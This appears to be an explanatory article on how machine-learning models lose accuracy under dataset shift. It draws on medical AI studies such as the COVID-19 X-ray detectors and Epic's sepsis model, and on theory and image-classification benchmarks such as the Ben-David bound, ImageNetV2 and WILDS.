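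The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined detectors whose training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. Many of these detectors took uninfected images from the same NIH collection, whose films date from 1992 to 2015, so none could show COVID-19. Any feature that identified an image as coming from NIH therefore also identified it as negative. The detectors were close to perfect on new images from the collections used in training but did much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers mapped which parts of an image drove the predictions and found text markers and image borders as well as lungs.

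DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital will not catch every shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. Zech and colleagues had given the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which appear in many of the films of collapsed lungs in the NIH data. A model that relies on the tube might do well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients in an emergency department.

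### How often radiology models do worse elsewhere

External validation means testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between 2015 and April 2021, that externally validated 86 algorithms. Seventy of the 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 81%.

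That figure counts any drop, however small, and chance alone would make about half of the algorithms look worse. The size of the drop is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 algorithms (49%) lost at least 0.05 and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. Serious losses were therefore common, but most algorithms did not have one. An earlier analysis in *Radiology artificial intelligence* of 77 direct comparisons found a similar pattern. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

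Yu and colleagues found no feature of a study that was associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't easily tell from a published paper how much accuracy a model might lose there. They note that the evidence is weakened by possible publication bias, which could hide failures, and by outside datasets that were usually smaller than the internal ones. They also advise caution when a model does better on outside data, since training data may have leaked into the test or the outside cases may be unrepresentative.

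Results from 2025 and 2026 are just as uneven. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models in that study lost an average of 0.05 in AUC, a moderate amount, when they moved to another manufacturer's scanner or another scanning protocol, though these changes have nothing to do with the patients' cancers.

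Other models performed poorly on outside data. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT*, published in 2025, tested three ways of predicting from a scan whether a throat tumour is linked to HPV. Their AUCs on outside data were 0.55, 0.58 and 0.70. The best of them found 91% of the HPV-positive patients but was right about only 47% of patients overall, so it must have given many false alarms. The study suggests overconfidence as a possible cause. It still describes methods of this type as robust, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

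Two reviews from September 2026 show the same spread outside radiology. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a brain-imaging model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an Indian hospital, while a voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of its training. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found an average sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of 92% in studies with only internal tests and 90% in studies with external ones. The averages are close, but the sensitivity in a new external study would be expected to fall anywhere from 32% to 99%, and only 9 of the 29 studies had tested externally.

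A model's average performance is little help to its user. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, asks how a clinician can be confident that a system suits a particular patient without knowing in depth how it was trained. A good result at one outside hospital doesn't show that the system will suit a patient at another.

### Have larger datasets removed the bias?

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether image datasets represent the visual world. They took images from twelve widely used datasets and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset each one came from. If all twelve had been fair samples of the same world, the classifier could only have guessed, but it did much better than chance. They also found that object recognisers trained on one dataset did poorly on others, and complained that researchers rarely checked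 for this.

Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections. YFCC has 100 million photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

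The network had learned systematic differences between the datasets, not just memorised its training images. When Liu and He randomly split a single dataset into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart, it did no better than chance on new images. They could not say how the real datasets differed, but they suspected differences in content, because the network still did well at telling those datasets apart after they blurred the images or distorted the colours.

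In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) give a less interesting explanation. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to one standard size leaves faint traces. They made meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to tell the datasets apart. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. Networks that saw only the traces of resizing, with the picture subtracted, did slightly better than networks that saw the whole image.

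They then grouped the images by content, using features from a vision model trained without labels, and compared the groups with the datasets. The match was only 47%, against 33% for chance. They conclude that the bias in content is real but much smaller than Liu and He's result suggests.

The objection about image size is convincing, but 47% probably understates the difference in content. Grouping finds the largest divisions, and two datasets can differ in content without falling into separate groups. Liu and He also reduced every image to 32 by 32 pixels in one test and still got 68.4%. Traces of resizing alone seem unlikely to explain that result.

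The distinction matters less for safety than it might seem. The metal tokens and inverted colours in the X-ray study were not medical content either, but the models could still exploit them. Such a trace does harm whenever it correlates with the answer in training but not in deployment.

The other half of the 2011 experiment is more directly relevant to performance. Liu and He trained a model on each of six large datasets, using a task that needs no labels, and measured its loss on all six. On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. A model trained on an equal mixture of the six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss (1.871, against 1.912 for the best model trained on a single dataset), though it did not beat any of the single-dataset models on the data they were trained for. Variety therefore helps a model that has to work in many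 places. With labelled data, the sources must also not differ so much in how often each answer occurs that a model can infer the answer from the source, as the two hospitals in the X-ray study showed.

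## What happens when the world changes after training?

A training sample can represent its population well when a developer collects it and badly a few years later if the process that generates the data changes. Statisticians call such a process non-stationary. Careful sampling cannot prevent this kind of dataset shift, because the new cases did not exist when the developer took the sample.

### Patterns of change

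Researchers usually sort changes by their timing. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, give medical examples that fit four common patterns:

- **Sudden change.** A new disease arrives. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches, failed to capture the swine flu epidemic.
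- **Gradual change.** Treatment improves over the years. Statins, which lower cholesterol, left older models of cardiovascular risk miscalibrated.
- **Seasonal change.** Influenza comes and goes with the calendar, so a model that has learned the average risk for the year will be too low in winter and too high in summer.
- **Recurring change.** Old conditions return, but on no fixed schedule. When a celebrity reveals a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask for tests, and presumably stop asking until the next such announcement.

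Staff can compare the weeks before and after a sudden change, but a gradual change has no single date that separates before from after. Staff also cannot tell from a three-month test whether a decline is seasonal or lasting. Old data become useful again when seasonal or other recurring conditions return, so a developer who discards the data may have to collect them again.

It also matters whether the world has changed or only the way people record it, which is called domain shift. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, the new test detects it in patients whom the old test would have cleared, so "detectable troponin" no longer indicates the same risk. Engineers may be able to correct for this by converting the new readings into the old ones. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari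 and colleagues, 2022) describes a change in the world itself, in which a model that learned the risk of death from COVID-19 before vaccination would dangerously overestimate it afterwards. To correct that model, engineers need outcomes from vaccinated patients.

Changes in recording practices can alter the labels a model is checked against as well as its inputs. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented sepsis diagnoses rose because hospitals received different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death. A sepsis model checked against those records could appear to miss more cases even if no more patients had sepsis.

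### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The alerts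 identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all cases, which better measures what the model added to the doctors' own judgement.

Epic's sepsis model was new, so its age is an unlikely explanation for the low score. The definition of sepsis also differed between the tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes alone, while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. The study therefore shows that the developer's test result did not carry over to one hospital system and its definition of sepsis, not that the model became less accurate over time.

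The evidence about changes over time comes from the pandemic. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts after false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the false alarms to changes in patient demographics. They add that COVID-19 fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first explanation describes a covariate shift and the second a concept shift, but their letter gives no accuracy figures to show how much each contributed.

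Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. Alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%.

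Part of that increase came from emptier wards, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and sent healthier patients home. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of those who remained, so emptier wards cannot explain the whole increase. The other alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored too high. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not separate these two causes. The main evidence that the alerts were spurious comes from Michigan staff, whose nurses had reported too many of them. Even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection.

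The model's AUC of 0.63 predates COVID-19, and the study of the pandemic compared numbers of alerts, so the two findings do not show that the pandemic reduced the model's AUC.

Other studies confirm that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a University of Michigan summary of research on nine hospitals, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between those results (heterogeneity index 99.7%).

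Epic has since replaced the model, though not everywhere. It began work on a successor in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022, as copied in the AI Incident Database). Epic told Becker's that the new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Each hospital can also tune it on data from its own past patients.

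*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. Alert thresholds still did not transfer between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

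All four systems had tuned the model just before the test, so the study gives little evidence of how long the improvement will last or how the model performs without tuning. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. When the meta-analysis appeared, Epic replied that it mostly covered first-generation models, as reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The reply is accurate, but it gives little reassurance to hospitals that still run one. Karandeep Singh, then at Michigan, co-wrote the letter and all three studies led by Wong, so these are not fully independent, although the meta-analysis came from a different group.

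### Four unchanged models, followed for up to two years

To see how a model decays over time, researchers need to follow it at one institution. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system had made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. The organisation did not retrain the models or alter their thresholds during the study.

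Kopanitsa compared pre-deployment test results with results from the first six months of use and from the period after that. The main measures were AUC and the calibration slope, which is ideally 1.

| System | AUC before deployment | AUC, first six months | AUC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
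| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. At System A's final slope of 0.71, if the model predicted that one patient's odds of transfer were ten times another's, the true ratio was only about five.

AUC, which measures ranking, and calibration slope fell in every system, but a large drop in one did not always come with a large drop in the other. System D had the largest drop in AUC and the smallest in slope. In Systems A and B, the slope fell clearly during the first six months while the AUC barely changed. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong in those months, although staff were already acting on distorted risk estimates.

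Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently failed first. The table supports this for Systems A and B, and more weakly for C. But in System D, the AUC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, when the uncertainty range for the slope still included 1.

In the same study, falling calibration was associated with missing inputs in all four systems and with slower data delivery in three. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Changes in patient demographics had no clear association with calibration in any system. This suggests that changes in how staff record and transmit data can harm a model's calibration even when the patients stay much the same.

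That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Four systems followed for two years provide fewer than 100 monthly observations. Two quantities that both drift over the same period will also correlate whether or not one causes the other. Since all four systems come from one anonymous organisation, systems elsewhere may decay at different rates.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can also cause the shift itself. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper. In the usual theory, the deployment distribution is fixed, whichever model the developer chooses. Here it depends on the model f in use, so we can write it as p*_f(x, y). The expected loss becomes

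E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p*_f

The model now affects the loss both through its predictions and by changing the cases it is used on. A model is performatively stable if, on the data its use produces, no other model would have a lower loss, so retraining on those data would give the same model. A stable model need not have the lowest loss overall, because using a different model might lead to outcomes that are easier to predict.

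A made-up hospital ward shows how the loop works. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication and 900 have a 5% risk. The model has learned both risks correctly. Nurses give anyone whose predicted risk is above 20% a preventive treatment that stops three quarters of complications. Treatment therefore reduces the number of complications among the 100 high-risk patients from 40 to 10.

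The model's predictions were correct for untreated patients, and acting on them spared 30 people a complication. By the usual measures, however, the model has decayed badly. It predicted a 40% risk for a group in which 10% had the complication, and its AUC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.54.

Suppose the hospital then retrains the model on the new records. The model learns that these patients have a 10% risk, which is below the threshold, so the nurses stop treating them. The complication rate returns to 40%, the next model learns that figure, and treatment starts again, so no prediction is stable. If the treatment prevented only a quarter of complications, the rate among treated patients would be 30%. This is still above the threshold, so a model that predicted 30% would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges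 to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

Warnings seem to change care. Siwicki reported in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* on a study from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The study is also evidence that a model with a modest AUC can be useful.

Feedback can make a model look better as well as worse. In the test of Epic's new version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch. This is only partly reassuring, because all four systems had used the old model's alerts before,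 and those alerts may already have affected the historical rates.

Kopanitsa raises the same concern about outcome data in general. It could apply to Systems A and B, which sent patients to staff for review or raised alerts and also had the largest losses in calibration slope. But the reported share of System A's cases that ended in a transfer to intensive care ranged only from 8.7% to 9.1%, so warnings probably did not prevent enough transfers to explain the whole decline, unless patients were also becoming sicker.

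Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital adopting a model in a new setting first run it without showing its output to clinicians. The predictions can't affect care during that period, so the hospital can compare them with outcomes they didn't influence. Once clinicians see the predictions, the hospital can no longer observe what would have happened without them.

### How common is decay?

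Some models rank patients almost as well after many years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from public hospitals in Hong Kong to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUC for predicting death was 0.852 for the oldest model and 0.878 for the newest, so a ten-year gap between training and testing lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Newer data did not always help, since the model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, 0.881. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury also kept a stable AUC from 2018 to 2021.

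A sepsis model for intensive care performed less well on later patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested the model, which was trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in its original period. How serious this is depends on what staff do after an alarm.

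Stable ranking did not guarantee accurate probabilities. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* froze a risk score in 2015 and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, and its calibration slope stayed close to 1. But in 2017 there were only 82.5 suicide attempts for every 100 the score predicted. The figure was 92 in 2019, 102 in 2021 and 90 in 2023. Because the error did not grow steadily, a correction based on one survey could have made later predictions worse. Scaled down to fit 2017, the score would have predicted about 81 attempts for every 100 that occurred in 2021.

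Calibration can also fail quickly. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model tested on 152 later patients had an AUC of 0.88 but a calibration slope of 0.58. None of its six inputs had changed significantly, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate change.

A model can still rank patients as well as before when its predicted probabilities are no longer accurate. AUC, which measures ranking, depends only on what patients with and without a condition look like, and pure label shift changes neither. If the disease becomes ten times as common, the AUC stays the same, but the predicted probabilities are far too low.

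These studies do not provide a general rate of decay for deployed models, because they all come from medicine and each followed only a few models, which were not a random sample. The tests on stored records may also be too favourable. Researchers can usually give the model complete inputs in one format, which removes the late and missing data that Kopanitsa found in live use. The models in these tests also do not influence treatment, so the feedback loop is absent. A hospital whose model was stable on stored records should still expect some additional loss of performance in use, and how much will depend partly on its own record-keeping.

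## Why does accuracy fall, and by how much?

Real deployments usually change in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model's accuracy falls. A small example that isolates one cause shows that accuracy can fall sharply even when the relation between inputs and answers, p(y|x), stays the same.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x² exactly, with no noise, and a developer fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The line with the smallest mean squared error is

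y = x − 1/6

Suppose a straight line is fitted to y = x² by least squares, using inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. Users then apply the line to inputs from 1 to 2. At x = 2 it gives 1.83, but the right answer is 4. Over the whole new range, the mean squared error is 1.34, about 240 times as large.

This is pure covariate shift. The new range is no harder for a straight line to fit, since the best line for it, y = 3x − 13/6, also has an error of 1/180. No line can match the curve everywhere, so training finds the line that best fits the training inputs, and that line fits poorly elsewhere.

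Covariate shift does no harm if two conditions hold: the family of models contains the true relation, and the training data suffice to find it. A developer who fitted a parabola could recover y = x² from any three noise-free points and use it anywhere. (If only one of the conditions holds, a shift may still be harmless by luck, because the new inputs happen to fall where the model is accurate.)

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose noisy data led the developer to x² + 0.1 · (x² − x + 1/6), which is a parabola but slightly wrong. Its mean squared error is 0.00006 from 0 to 1, too small to notice, but 0.013 from 1 to 2, again about 240 times as large.

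In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give an example in which the model family is exactly right but the data still can't determine its parameters. They simulated an epidemic with the standard equations, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. They then fitted the same equations to the early case counts. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference.

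For example, the invented values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But the predicted peak is about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and under 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on the value of D at which the search started.

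### A limit on the damage

Is there any general limit on how much accuracy a model can lose? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for problems with two classes. For every model h in a family of models:

err\*(h) ≤ err0(h) + ½ · d + λ

Here err0(h) is the model's error rate under the training distribution and err\*(h) its error rate under the deployment distribution.

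The distance d concerns only the inputs. Two models in the family may disagree on a different share of inputs in training than in deployment, and ½ · d is the largest such difference across all pairs. For example, if two models disagree on 2% of training inputs and 30% of deployment inputs, ½ · d is at least 0.28.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint model's error rates in training and deployment. The best joint model is the one in the family for which this sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both distributions.

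We can prove the bound by adding up rates of error and disagreement. In deployment, h can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most ½ · d higher than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

An analyst can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but λ includes the error rate in deployment, so checking it requires deployment labels. Kellis's worst case, in which every label flips, shows why those labels matter. A model that was perfect in training has err0 = 0, and d = 0 because the inputs have not changed, but the model is now wrong every time. The bound still holds because any model that is right about a case in training is wrong about it in deployment, which makes λ equal to 1. Without deployment labels, the analyst would see only that err0 and d are both 0, and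 would have no sign that the model was failing.

The bound is also very loose, because d depends on the worst pair of models in the family, even if their disagreement has nothing to do with the task. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a network could almost always tell which hospital had taken a film. That network and one that always gives the same answer would disagree on almost every film from one hospital and almost none from the other. If the family of pneumonia models includes both, ½ · d is close to 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%, but the study's pneumonia models did only moderately worse at the other hospital.

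Estimating d from a sample loosens the bound further, because the full theorem adds a term for estimation error. For a linear classifier with nine inputs and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution, that term alone adds 0.57 to the bound at 95% confidence. Ben-David and colleagues chose d to improve on an older distance, which compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs. The older distance is never smaller than d, and in general nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample.

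The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what has to stay the same than for predicting losses.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Large neural networks have the same problem as the epidemic model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. If those models behave differently after a shift, the developer cannot use that score to choose among them.

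In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also made 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million other images, varying only the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

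| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The four altered versions are at their highest severity. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, and the test covers 113 of ImageNet's categories.

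The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but on pixelated images their accuracy would typically range from about 15% to 24%. A copy's standard score did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

Even so, the seed explains only a small part of the loss. Every copy lost around 50 points or more on pixelated images, and the seed changed the result by a few points either way. On ObjectNet the seed hardly mattered. Underspecification in this experiment explains why a developer can't tell the better copies from the worse ones, but it doesn't explain the average fall.

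Spurious features are one possible cause. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helps predict the label in the training data, every well-trained copy of the model will use it and fail when it is absent. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that changing the random seed produces only a few of the models that would score equally well, so the variation may be larger than their experiment found.

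Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Many variants occur together so often that one can replace another as a predictor, and each model used a different selection. The models did about equally well on new British participants but varied much more on people from other backgrounds. Their scores on the two groups were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

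### How much image classifiers lost

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new test set, after researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost a decade. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and gave paid online workers the original instructions for checking them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the resulting 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

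Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of images must differ in some way that they had missed despite careful copying.

They tested one possibility by making three versions of the new set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many workers, on average, had agreed that an image showed the named object.

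| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs, but accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. A detail of data cleaning that most users would never hear about changed accuracy as much as years of progress in model design.

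This does not fully explain the main result. Workers selected the original images only 71% of the time, so the first version should have been no harder than the old test. But each image's selection rate came from as few as ten workers, so some images scored high by luck. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. If they are right, much of the drop came from images that were harder than their selection rates indicated. The models still got those images wrong, but ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence than it first seemed that an almost invisible shift can lower accuracy by ten points.

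Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured how models perform when images are visibly damaged. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to the standard test images, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The models had not trained on any of them. For each kind of damage, they divide a model's total error rate over the five levels by AlexNet's total, then average the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

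The result is less encouraging when converted back into ordinary error rates. ResNet-50 got 23.9% of clean images wrong and about 61% of damaged ones. Its error rate on damaged images ranged from 32% when only the brightness changed to 77% under one type of noise. AlexNet's error rate rose from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on damaged ones. ResNet-50, the newer network, was better on both, but damage added 37 points to its error rate and 35 to AlexNet's. Larger networks reduced this gap. One of them, ResNeXt-101, had a clean error rate of 21.0%, only a little below ResNet-50's, but a much better corruption score of 62.2%.

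A network that copes with artificial noise may still fail in a new country or hospital. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue samples from a new hospital, wildlife photographs from new cameras, and reviews by new customers.

A model may be less accurate on deployment data than on new data from its training distribution because the deployment task is harder for any model. For example, if wheat grows more densely in North America than in Europe, heads of wheat would be harder to find there, even for a model trained on North American fields. The common approach compares one model's accuracy on the two distributions and attributes the difference to the shift. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues instead trained a second model on a mixture that included the new region, and tested both models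 on that region. These second models did well on both distributions, so the task had not simply become harder.

Performance fell substantially on all ten datasets. The measure for species recognition was macro F1, which scores the model on each species and averages the results. A species' score is high only if the model finds most pictures of that species and rarely applies its name to another. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on new cameras. A model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included both.

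These figures cannot show how often real shifts are harmful, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out datasets where a real shift made little difference, including object recognition for driving in new places and rating reviews written by new Yelp users. The radiology review by Yu and colleagues gives a better rough idea of frequency, since it included algorithms regardless of their results.

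### Accuracy on the line

The models in the ImageNetV2 experiment lost accuracy in a strikingly regular way. Recht and colleagues could estimate a model's new accuracy from its old one with a single formula:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy before. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained almost all of the variation for ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996) and satellite images (R² = 0.984). Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the settings moved a model only along the line.

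The lines are straightest on a stretched scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a share a of the standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2. Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model that explains why this might work. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ). If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

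accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the stretched scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill for every test set, so plotting models' accuracies on one test set against their accuracies on another also gives a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on that scale.

This suggests another explanation for the smaller losses among better models. Recht and colleagues took the slope of 1.11 as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, but the best model may have lost fewer points only because a given increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points when accuracy is high. Subtracting the same 0.33 from AlexNet and from the best model on the stretched scale predicts new accuracies of 43% and 73%, close to the actual 44.0% and 72.2%.

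Miller and colleagues add a geometric explanation. They consider two classes of points in a high-dimensional space and a shift that moves the classes in a random direction. That direction is almost at right angles to the one any given linear classifier relies on, so the random part of the shift harms all the classifiers about equally. The theory also predicts that the line should break in some cases, such as when an adversary aims a shift at particular models or when the pattern of added noise differs from the natural variation in the data. In a test of the noise prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, ordinary random noise gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same correlations as the images gave 0.93.

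The results complement Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which permits a wide range of accuracies and comes close to a prediction only if accuracy hardly changes. In practice, accuracy after a shift was often much lower, but highly predictable from accuracy on the usual test. A developer can therefore choose the model that does best on the usual test, because it will probably also do best in deployment. Predicting how accurate that model will be requires labels from the new distribution, which are needed to find the line relating the two accuracies.

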